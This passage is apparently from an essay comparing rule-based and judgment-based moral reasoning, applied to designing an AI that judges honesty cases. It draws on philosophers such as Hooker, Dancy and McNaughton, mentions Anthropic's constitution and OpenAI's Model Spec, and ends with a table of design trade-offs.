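A designer might want rules even if morality has no underlying principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right, from guides, which help people act well. A person could consistently reject standards and rely on guides, although according to the encyclopedia, no particularist is known to have done so.

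Brad Hooker's practical argument for principles is that they make people more predictable. People gain a great deal from cooperating, and to cooperate they have to predict what others will do and be willing to rely on it. Tom can plan his move only if he can trust what his friends tell him about Saturday. Hooker thinks people who decide every case afresh are harder to predict, and so harder to trust, than people who follow shared principles. Dancy replies that people can judge case by case and still behave predictably.

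Generalists also weaken their argument from predictability when they defend principles that are full of exceptions and need judgment to apply. They would have to show that such principles, combined with judgment, make people more predictable than judgment alone. Similarly, a user can read three rules about bluffing and predict what a system will say, but with three hundred rules the user would have to run the system to find out, as with a language model.

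McKeever and Ridge also argue that principles help guard against special pleading, which means interpreting one's duties in one's own favour without noticing. A principle adopted before the temptation arose is harder to bend. Stating it publicly also helps, because an exception made for convenience then looks like a lack of commitment. The encyclopedia cites George Ainslie's evidence that public resolutions help people stop smoking, apparently by blocking the thought that one cigarette makes no difference. Dancy's remedy is to look at the case again, as hard as one can, and ask whether one is really so different from other people. His opponents doubt that this would help much, given human nature.

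An AI judge has no personal stake in the case, but the person describing it does. Ruth wants to keep her Saturday free, so she might tell the judge that she and Tom are always playing tricks on each other, hoping that her story about being ill will pass as part of a game. A judge that responds to every detail of context gives her many ways to influence its verdict. Rule 3 gives her fewer, because it requires that Tom had agreed to play that particular game. A clarifying question helps only if she answers truthfully.

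On the other side, David McNaughton regards moral principles as "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". He complains that people who rely on them force complicated situations into familiar categories. The fixed penalty for dishonesty does this when it makes a bluff count as wrong because the game is dull. Allowing some judgment alongside the principles doesn't fully answer him, since he thinks the principles distort that judgment.

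The encyclopedia cites research in other fields, much of which suggests that rules outperform expert judgment. This gives the generalists only limited support, because we can check a prediction about a patient against what later happens, but no later event will reveal whether Ruth wronged Tom. The research is a better argument for using rules to establish the facts, such as whether Tom agreed to play, than for using them to decide what those facts imply about honesty.

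Stephen Darwall argues that people need public principles to hold each other to account. Particularists can answer that Tom could hold Ruth to account by citing the facts of the case, namely that he was counting on her and that nobody was playing a game. A system that gave such facts as its reasons would be accountable in the same way, provided that changing those facts changed its answer.

Developers of language models now use both approaches. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, though it grants that rules are more predictable and harder to argue around. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for the gravest harms, such as helping to create weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. It also sets a very high standard of honesty but applies it only to sincere assertions, so a false line in a role-play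 the user set up is not a lie. Ross treated fiction much the same way. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, contains some rules that nobody may override and many default guidelines that users or the context can change. These documents describe what the developers intend, and a tester would still have to check whether the models comply.

### Combining the designs

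The choice depends on how varied the cases are and on who gains from a lenient verdict. For everyday advice, a sensible combined design would ask one or two questions, apply written rules to the most common disablers (consent, release from a promise, an agreed game), and leave other cases to a language model. The design should rely more on the rules when users have a strong motive to misdescribe what they did, and more on the model's judgment when cases are unusual, because rules will miss more of what matters in them.

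| Design | What it does with the bluff | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent value scores | Lowers the score for honesty if it recognises the game | Handles exceptions nobody wrote down; users can inspect each value | Gives no reason for a low score; may mix up importance and uncertainty |
| Asking first | Finds out that Tom had agreed to play | Works from short descriptions; shows the user which facts matter | Takes time; relies on truthful answers; needs another design to make the judgment |
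| Defeasible rules or arguments | Switches off the rule against false statements | Separates outweighed reasons from disabled ones; users can predict and check it | Misses exceptions and values that nobody supplied |
| Whole-case judgment, values named afterwards | Probably approves of the bluff, then offers an explanation | Copes with varied and detailed stories; needs no list of values | The values it names may have played no part in the verdict; users can't predict it from stated rules |
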